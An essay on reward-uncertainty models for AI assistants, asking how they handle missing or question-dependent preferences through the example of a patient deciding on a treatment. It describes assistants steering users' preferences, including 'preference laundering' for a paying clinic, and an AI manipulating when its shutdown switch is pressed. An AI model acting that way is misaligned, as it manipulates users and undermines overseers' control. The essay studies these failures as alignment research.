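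Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by having the AI learn what the answer would have been under a fixed default policy. For Mara, this might be the answer she would have given if nobody had switched the assistant on. The assistant then can't gain by choosing questions that steer her answer. But if the clinic's form asks about closeness first, the clinic has chosen her answer instead. The method prevents the assistant from steering her, but it gives no reason to treat the default answer as her real preference.

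### Can an assistance game avoid steering?

In an assistance game, the true reward is fixed before play begins and the AI's actions can't change it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, therefore argues that an optimal AI in such a game can't rig its learning relative to the game's prior. Armstrong replies in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that the AI may still behave as if it were rigging its learning, because of how it has to explain what people do.

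The essay's main example is heroin. A person would normally refuse it if asked beforehand, but say yes if asked after being given some. Wording the question differently could reverse either answer. An AI that assumes people know their own reward function has to find one that explains all these answers, and one candidate is that the person wants heroin if someone forces it on them before asking. An AI that accepted this explanation would conclude that forcing heroin on the person was the best plan. It could reach this conclusion by predicting how people would react, without giving anyone heroin, tricking itself or breaking Bayes' rule.

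Banning AI systems from changing preferences would go too far. The essay also imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Most people would be happy for an AI to encourage this person to try one. To distinguish encouraging strawberries from encouraging heroin, an AI needs an account of which influences are acceptable, which a reward function and Bayes' rule don't supply. Shah replies that his claim was only about rigging. He agrees that updating over all reward functions on the assumption that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe".

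Mara's case is harder in one respect because, if she began with no preference, an assistant that talked her into the treatment wouldn't be overriding anything she wanted. The person in the heroin example refused at the start, so the AI could violate an earlier preference. Mara's situation is closer to the essay's example of medical consent, where an AI may operate only if the patient agrees. If the AI believes the operation would help, it has a reason to persuade the patient.

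*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies AI systems whose actions can change θ. In its example, a recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate the first conspiracy video at −100 but, once changed, would rate each later one at 100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, it shows him conspiracy theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

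Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that some reward undesirable influence, while the others are so cautious that the AI often has to do nothing. The researchers also find that, with a different story, the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable.

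Mara's original preferences don't rank X and O, so an objective based on them gives the assistant no guidance. An objective based on her later preferences does, but the assistant can influence those preferences, so it will steer her towards whichever preference it expects to score higher or finds easier to satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about AI that steers people towards careers they haven't ranked. The banker and doctor example suggests how this could happen without ill intent. If an AI adviser is scored on how well a student satisfies whatever goal the student ends up with, it has a reason to encourage the easier goal. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant whose reward depends on its instructions gains by persuading people to give instructions that are easy to satisfy.

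Steering can also serve the company that runs the assistant. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. A system that has learned which arguments convince a particular person is well placed to do this. For instance, if the clinic paid Mara's assistant a commission, the assistant could earn it by talking mostly about closeness and then truthfully report that she wanted the treatment.

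*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who spend a long time on tempting content they don't really value. Users who plan far enough ahead can train the algorithm by refusing such content, while short-sighted users end up serving the algorithm's goal. A small effort that signals disinterest, such as an extra click, makes the training easier. But Shirali assumes that each user has a fixed true interest throughout a session. Planning ahead wouldn't help Mara in the same way, because she has no preference between X and O to guide the assistant towards.

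Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a reference policy. For Mara, this may mean comparing a preference for the treatment with no preference at all, and it isn't clear how to measure that distance. When preferences can't be observed, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would do instead. If Mara would sign 50% of the time without the assistant and 90% of the time with it, the shift is measurable. But this measure would miss the assistant's influence if people like Mara would have chosen at random and it gave them strong convictions, half for signing and half against.

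### Is anything lost?

A defender of these models can reply that the assistant's false belief doesn't harm Mara. If she has no preference between X and O, neither choice goes against her preferences, even though the assistant may have booked the treatment because it calculated a meaningless 10. She has also been spared weeks of worry and a hundred questions.

This argument holds for many everyday choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. An assistant that refused to act without a justified ranking would be useless for planning the trip.

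The argument works for a single choice but can fail for a series, as in the money pump. If the assistant books the treatment with the £1,000 payment (X+), cancels it, and later books it without the payment, no step goes against Mara's preferences, yet she has lost £1,000. An assistant that checks only individual steps against her preferences can leave her with something she likes less than what she had.

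She may also regret the treatment, but that alone wouldn't show that the assistant chose wrongly, since she might have regretted staying as she was too. A lack of regret proves even less if the assistant helped form the preferences by which she judges the treatment. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her AI to help her eat healthily. It instead soothes her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

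A stronger reply is that Mara may form a preference later. Suppose that within a year she will come to want the treatment or to reject it, with equal probability, making X worth 1 or −1 to her. Booking it now has an expected value of 0, while waiting and letting her decide is worth 0.5. The assistant calculated the same 0.5 when it believed she had a hidden preference, but now it would be waiting to give her time to form one, and asking her every day might interfere with that. If she never forms a preference, she gains nothing from waiting and loses whatever the treatment would have added to that year.

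Even if Mara has no preference between having the treatment and not having it, she may strongly prefer to make the decision herself. This second preference would be real, and the assistant would go against it by booking without asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly say that when a choice is hard, good assistants help the person make an informed decision and don't claim to know which option is best.

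A defender could add the preference for being asked to the model. Suppose it is worth 3 to Mara. In the first example, deferring to uninformative answers would then be worth 6 + 3 = 9, still less than the 10 for booking. The assistant would override her real wish to be asked because of an average that measures nothing. A larger bonus for asking would change the decision, but the designer would have to set it high enough to outweigh any false estimate the assistant might make. Some people would also rather not be asked, and Mara herself might be glad to let the assistant pick between Lisbon and Barcelona.

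All these objections are stronger when a choice is irreversible. If Mara dislikes Lisbon, she loses a week and can go to Barcelona next year. But she can't get private thoughts back if she later decides that she wants them. Neth uses Russell's example of an AI considering a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. Many people may have no settled view about the colour of the sky, but they would still expect the AI to ask before changing it.

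Staying as she is could become irreversible too. If the clinic were closing next week, waiting would also decide the matter, so the assistant couldn't protect her future preferences by doing nothing. It could still tell her about the deadline and let her choose. If the clinic will still be open next year, booking now takes away a choice she might want later, and her lack of a preference today doesn't justify doing that without asking her.

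## Whether reward-uncertainty models can be extended to missing preferences

People who accept that some preferences are missing disagree about what to do with reward-uncertainty models. Benavoli and colleagues would extend the models to include incomplete preferences. Spizzirri thinks the problem returns as soon as the system has to act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would drop preferences as the target and have general-purpose assistants follow standards for good assistants.

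### Letting people say that they can't compare

The simplest extension is to let Mara answer "I can't compare them". In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note that designers commonly attribute such answers to irrationality and discard them.

To learn from the answer, the assistant needs a likelihood for it. Benavoli and colleagues describe one for a person who has a single utility function but can't perceive small differences. She picks an option if it is better by more than some amount σ, and otherwise declines to choose. An assistant with this model would conclude that the treatment (X) and staying as she is (O) are nearly equal for Mara.

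Her other answers could prove this model wrong. Suppose she always notices an extra £1,000, so each £1,000 is worth more than σ to her. Suppose she also can't compare O with either the treatment alone or the treatment plus £2,000. Then both versions of the treatment must be within σ of O, and so within 2σ of each other. But the extra £2,000 is worth more than 2σ to her, so no single utility function with a fixed σ fits her answers.

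An assistant that mistakes a missing preference for poor eyesight also has a reason not to ask her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a person is always worse than deciding for her if the robot is certain of her utilities and the two options are within σ of each other.

Even with the new answer, the assistant can't tell a missing preference from an unknown one. Drago and colleagues say that people may find options incomparable because they lack information, the question is ambiguous, or their objectives conflict. Their model covers only conflicting objectives. If Mara couldn't compare the options because she hadn't read the clinic's figures, the assistant would wrongly infer that her objectives conflict.

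### Learning several utility functions

Benavoli and colleagues also show how a robot could learn two utility functions at once. In their example, a simulated person could select both options when each was better under a different function. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the robot recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that would not affect the choices.

Drago and colleagues use four answers: the person prefers one option, prefers the other, finds them equal or can't compare them. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be X's advantages over O on two objectives. Each answer gets a score:

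- **Prefers X:** (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- **Prefers O:** −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- **Equal:** α
- **Can't compare:** γ × √2 × (the standard deviation of δ₁ and δ₂) + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The standard deviation is large when one option is much better on some objectives and much worse on others, and γ controls how much this affects the answer. In the earlier table, X was better than O by 4 on closeness and worse by 3 on privacy. With γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0, Mara says she can't compare them 70% of the time. If X improves by 0.5 on both objectives, she still says so 67% of the time. This is roughly the pattern that the small-improvement test is designed to detect, and a model with one utility function and constant noise can't produce it.

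But the model adds the two objectives, so, like averaging, it needs a common scale for closeness and privacy. It estimates this scale from the preferences Mara states. If most of those were answers to questions about closeness, the wording of the questions would determine how much weight closeness gets relative to privacy.

There are also limits to what the model can learn from the answers. With two objectives, it can't learn which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utility functions can fit equally well. The designer must also know the number of objectives beforehand. Training may also settle on a solution that is only locally best. The guaranteed accuracy then includes an error that more data doesn't remove and that grows with how often people say they can't compare the options. Drago and colleagues have a method that avoids this,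 but only for two objectives.

### What Proposition 5 guarantees

When Mara has to choose without a preference, her choices look like mistakes, and a robot that is certain of her utilities then stops deferring to her. Proposition 5 of Benavoli and colleagues is meant to give the robot a reason to defer again. In this version, the human has several utility functions and keeps O unless X is better under all of them. An action is dominated if another is better under every function.

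| | The robot is certain of her utilities | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | Deferring is never dominated | Deferring is never dominated |
| She sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is always dominated | It depends on the case |

This is an improvement because saying "I can't compare them" no longer counts as a mistake. But Benavoli and colleagues add that the results hold where one action is strictly better than the other. Otherwise, the robot remains undecided and "no action is taken".

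The restriction matters. Suppose the assistant is sure that Mara can't rank X and O, but has two equally likely hypotheses about why:

| | X's advantage for closeness | X's advantage for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | +4 | −1 |
| Second hypothesis | −1 | +4 |
| Average | +1.5 | +1.5 |

If the assistant asks Mara, she keeps O under either hypothesis, so deferring gains nothing. Booking the treatment without asking gains an average of 1.5 on each of closeness and privacy. Booking therefore dominates deferring, even though Mara never makes mistakes and has no preference under either hypothesis. The assistant models her as having several utility functions but still averages over its own uncertainty, and the average again produces a preference she doesn't have.

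A designer could forbid this averaging and let the assistant book only if X is better under every function in every hypothesis. The assistant would then ask Mara, but it would also have far fewer reasons to do anything other than ask.

Proposition 5 also keeps the original assumption that the robot is discovering something fixed, because the human's set of utility functions exists before the robot asks anything. This assumption fits the case where Mara reads both consent forms and remains undecided, but not the case where she can't compare the options in March and wants the treatment in April because of the form she read in between. In the second case, the model has to treat one of her answers as a mistake, although both were accurate when she gave them.

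### Giving "no preference" a probability

Another repair keeps the single utility functions and adds a hypothesis that Mara has no preference. Suppose the assistant gives this hypothesis a probability of 30%. It gives 42% to her wanting the treatment, in which case X is worth 1, and 28% to her not wanting it, in which case X is worth −1. O is worth 0.

The learning works well. Suppose that under the no-preference hypothesis, she picks X 70% of the time when a question mentions closeness and 30% when it mentions privacy. Under the other two hypotheses, she names her preferred option 80% of the time, whatever the wording. If she picks X after a question about closeness and O after one about privacy, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she has no preference from 30% to about 57%.

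Choosing is where the repair breaks down. Before those two answers, the expected utility of the treatment is

0.42 × 1 + 0.28 × (−1) + 0.30 × ? = 0.14 + 0.30 × ?

Any number in place of the question mark would rank X above O, below O or equal to it, and the hypothesis is that Mara ranks them in none of these ways. Entering 0 would treat her as indifferent and repeat the mistake about the £1,000. *Why Not Subagents?* also shows that indifference can't represent a missing preference.

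The assistant could leave out the 30% and rescale the rest. The treatment would then be worth 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.2, and the assistant would choose as if Mara certainly had a preference.

It is better to enter two numbers. Suppose that, if she has no preference, X is better by 1.2 for closeness and worse by 1 for privacy. X is then worth 0.14 + 0.36 = 0.50 under the closeness function and 0.14 − 0.30 = −0.16 under the privacy function. The results have opposite signs, so the assistant doesn't rank the options either. If it were more confident that any preference she had was for X, say 56% against 14%, both results would be positive and it would favour X.

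That behavior seems sensible, but it depends on how the 1.2 and −1 compare with the 1 and −1 in the other hypotheses. If the designer made the first pair ten times larger, the assistant would be undecided in both cases. Nothing Mara says when she has no preference could show which scale is right.

### Keeping the status quo

An assistant that can't rank two options still has to do something. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, it would leave things as they are unless a change was better under every utility function.

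Under this rule, every change the assistant makes is an improvement according to all the functions, so no series of changes can leave Mara with something worse than she started with.

Its weakness is that the starting point can decide the outcome. If Mara has no booking, the assistant doesn't make one. If the clinic automatically books in every patient's sibling and lets them cancel, the assistant keeps her booking, even though her preferences are the same. For a permanent treatment, a designer would have to define the status quo as Mara's present condition, not her present booking. That choice is reasonable, but it doesn't come from her utility functions.

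### Two permitted swaps

Without inertia, the assistant could make the earlier mistake of cancelling a paid treatment and rebooking it unpaid. Under u₁ and u₂, the sequence looks like this:

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment with the payment (X+) | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Staying as she is (O) | 4 | 6 |
| Treatment without the payment (X) | 8 | 3 |

Swapping X+ for O raises u₂ and lowers u₁, and swapping O for X does the reverse. Mara has no preference against either swap, but she ends up 0.5 worse off under both functions.

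Her preferences allow these swaps but don't require them, so anyone trying to exploit her might fail. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has devised a sequence of offers that forces the loss. Suppose Mara has £1,000 and a booking for the treatment, and small sums of money don't give her a preference between having the treatment and not having it. The clinic makes her four offers, one at a time, and she knows in advance what they will be. If she accepts one, the sequence ends, and if she refuses them all, she keeps her booking.

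1. The treatment with £900.
2. The treatment with £800.
3. Staying as she is, with £100.
4. Staying as she is, with nothing.

She works backwards from offer 4, which she might accept or refuse because she has no preference between staying with nothing and the treatment with £1,000. She would therefore accept offer 3, since refusing might leave her with nothing instead of £100 and can't lead to anything she prefers to staying with £100. Offer 2 is then a choice between the treatment with £800 and staying with £100, and she might pick either. At offer 1, she accepts £900 because refusing might leave her with £800 and can't lead to anything she prefers. She could have kept £1,000 by refusing every offer.

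The argument is ingenious but needs two assumptions. The first is that Mara won't risk a worse outcome when she has no chance of a better one, which seems sensible. The second is that she judges each choice only by the options still open to her, which is easier to reject. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best such arguments against circular preferences.

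### Remembering what she turned down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that agents who don't maximise expected utility can still avoid such losses. He proposes that they never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a similar rule for whole plans, so that an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

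The rule prevents both losses. Once Mara has given up X+ for O, she can't swap O for X, because X is worse than X+. In Gustafsson's sequence, she can't accept £800 after refusing £900, or nothing after refusing £100. Refusing offer 1 can then lead only to staying with £100 or to the treatment with £1,000. The treatment with £1,000 is better than the treatment with £900, and staying with £100 isn't worse, so she refuses offer 1.

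Gustafsson regards an option that is no longer available as a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect what Mara does next. This principle is fair for someone who has a preference among the remaining options. But Mara has none, so she can let her earlier refusals guide her without giving up anything she prefers, and doing so avoids a sure loss. An assistant can also keep a perfect record of those refusals.

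The rule works less well if her preferences change. Suppose that in March, when she has no preference, she refuses the treatment with £1,000. By June she firmly wants the treatment, but the clinic has stopped paying. Applied rigidly, the rule would forbid the assistant to book it, because the treatment without the money is worse than what she refused in March. The refusal should stop counting once she forms a preference. But if a leading question produced that preference, the assistant must decide whether the preference should override the record, and the rule doesn't cover that case.

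### Opaque sweetening

An assistant usually chooses between plans with uncertain results, so a repair must also cover gambles. In the earlier pair of coin tosses, the first gave Mara an improved X or O, and the second gave her the plain version of the opposite option. Hare calls this opaque sweetening, because Mara knows that the first toss will give her a sweetener but not which option will come with it.

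Francis and Gustafsson describe two principles that conflict in this case. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the sweetened toss because it gives her the same chances of better outcomes. Statewise Maximality allows her to have no preference because, however the coin lands, she won't prefer what she gets to what the other toss would have given her.

The main argument for Statewise Maximality is that Mara can defer to what she would think with full information. She knows that once the coin has landed she will have no preference, so she may as well have none now. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a different pair of gambles. One gives the treatment plus £1,000 on heads and the treatment alone on tails, and the other does the reverse. Mara knows that she won't be indifferent between the results once the coin lands, but she should clearly be indifferent beforehand. So she can't always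 adopt the attitude she knows she will have later.

They also argue from the reasons behind her preferences. Closeness favours one toss if the coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails, so it cancels out, and so does privacy. Only the sweetener is left, and it favours the sweetened toss. This argument is convincing for ordinary gambles, and it agrees with the unanimity rule.

Hare's rule, prospectism, allows an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one way of completing the person's preferences. Martin Peterson objected that a person who follows it can end up worse off through a series of permitted swaps. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) refines the rule to avoid this objection by using all the coherent completions together.

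However, taking the sweetener can be a serious mistake when Mara's own answer serves as the coin toss. Suppose she has no preference but will say "treatment" or "stay" with equal probability. If the assistant does what she says, she gets X or O at even odds. If somebody offered her £1,000 for the assistant to do the opposite of what she says, doing the opposite would give her X+ or O+ at even odds. Both Stochastic Dominance and the unanimity rule favour doing the opposite.

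*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a similar danger in an AI with an off switch. The AI has no preference between outcomes where someone presses the switch and outcomes where no one does, but it prefers some outcomes without a press to others. It can cause a press in some situations and prevent one in others, which keeps the overall odds of a press the same but improves the results when no one presses the switch. A comment on the post explains that this is still bad because the switch is meant to let people choose when to press it.

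In Mara's case, being overruled is surely part of the outcome, and she would hate it. But the assistant will take this into account only if the designer has included it in the model.

### Putting her decision first

Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility for shutdown instructions. Such a utility compares options on one value first and moves on to the next only if they tie. If following a shutdown instruction comes first, no amount of success at other tasks can outweigh it. A large fixed bonus for obeying would be less safe, because the gains from enough tasks could eventually exceed it.

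In Mara's case, the first value could be that she makes irreversible decisions about herself. The assistant would then never book the treatment without asking her, however large the average it had calculated. This also fixes the earlier problem that a bonus of 3 for asking was too small.

However, strict priorities can prevent useful actions. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot forbidden to kill might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Almost every action also has some small irreversible effect, so the designer would still have to decide which effects matter enough for the assistant to stop and ask.

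### Does a final choice bring back hidden weights?

The status quo rule is a counterexample to Spizzirri's claim that a system with several objectives must weight them implicitly when it acts, unless it picks arbitrarily or asks a person. Suppose the assistant implicitly gave closeness a weight of w and privacy a weight of 1 − w. X's weighted advantage over O would be 4w − 3(1 − w), or 7w − 3. If Mara already has X and the assistant won't swap it for O, w must be at least 3/7. If she has O and the assistant won't swap it for X with 0.5 added, w can be at most 2.5/7. No w satisfies both conditions, so the assistant can't be using a fixed weight.

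Agents that avoid money pumps by following a plan are a harder case. In a reply to *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley concedes that these agents act as if they had completed their preferences when they face such a pump. If Mara can get X+, O or X, she rules out only X, as if she preferred O to X. But if she can get O+, X or O, she rules out only O, as if she preferred X to O. How she seems to complete her preferences therefore depends on her options, so her choices don't reveal a permanent weight.

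That defence weakens as plans grow longer. An assistant that made one plan for the whole of Mara's life would face only one set of options, and so need only one completion. A related complaint, in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, is that Petersen's rule moves all the completing to the first step. So the objection has some force against an assistant that plans everything in advance, although it is wrong about a single choice.

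Avoiding hidden weights can also mean that an assistant rarely acts. Suppose a typical change has a 60% chance of being better under each of Mara's utility functions, independently of the others. It is better under both of two functions 36% of the time, under all of five about 8% of the time, and under all of ten about 0.6% of the time. If the assistant is also unsure what the functions are and requires unanimity across its hypotheses, it will act even less often.

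The independence assumption exaggerates the problem, because many improvements, such as a cheaper train at the same time, are better in every way. The status quo rule also allows more action than it seems to. If Lisbon and Barcelona are both better than staying at home under every function, the assistant can book either one without ranking them. But the rule would often stop the assistant from acting on the choices people most want help with. In those cases, the assistant could explain the conflict to Mara and let her decide. Spizzirri objects that asking a person about every decision doesn't scale. That is a problem for a thousand small choices a day, but the assistant could still ask about a single permanent treatment.

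### Addition or replacement

Extending reward-uncertainty models seems to be enough when the gaps in a person's preferences are stable. An assistant could learn a set of utility functions, let people say that they can't compare options, remember which options they rejected, and prioritize their control over irreversible decisions. Each of these changes has drawbacks. The designer could keep Bayesian learning, but would have to drop the assumption that the assistant can always average its uncertainty into a single ranking.

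Preferences that are created by asking about them are a bigger challenge, because the assistant has no fixed set of functions to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences depend too much on time and context to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. They would instead target the ideal of a good assistant, using standards that everyone with a stake in the system can negotiate and agree on. Such a standard might require Mara's assistant to present the cases for closeness and privacy together, tell her about deadlines and leave the decision to her. The assistant could do this without knowing whether she had a preference.

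But this replacement doesn't remove the need for preference learning, since a good assistant still has to know which groceries Mara likes. The standards can also have gaps. For example, a standard requiring assistants to be helpful and to respect people's independence wouldn't settle how hard to press Mara for an answer before the clinic closes. People would have to agree on that in advance, and they might not.

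The proposals so far rest mostly on proofs and simulations. A stronger test would use three kinds of simulated user: one with a hidden preference, one with a stable gap in their preferences, and one whose preferences depend on how questions are worded. A successful repair would have to distinguish them more often than an ordinary Bayesian assistant does, and reach the same conclusions when the designer changed the zero point or scale of the utilities. It would have to avoid a sure loss over a long series of offers, while remaining nearly as useful as the ordinary assistant to people whose preferences are complete. For users whose preferences depend on the wording, the test would also have to show that the assistant's choice of questions didn't push them towards whichever answer was easier to satisfy. An assistant that only learns a fixed set of utility functions cannot represent that last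 requirement.
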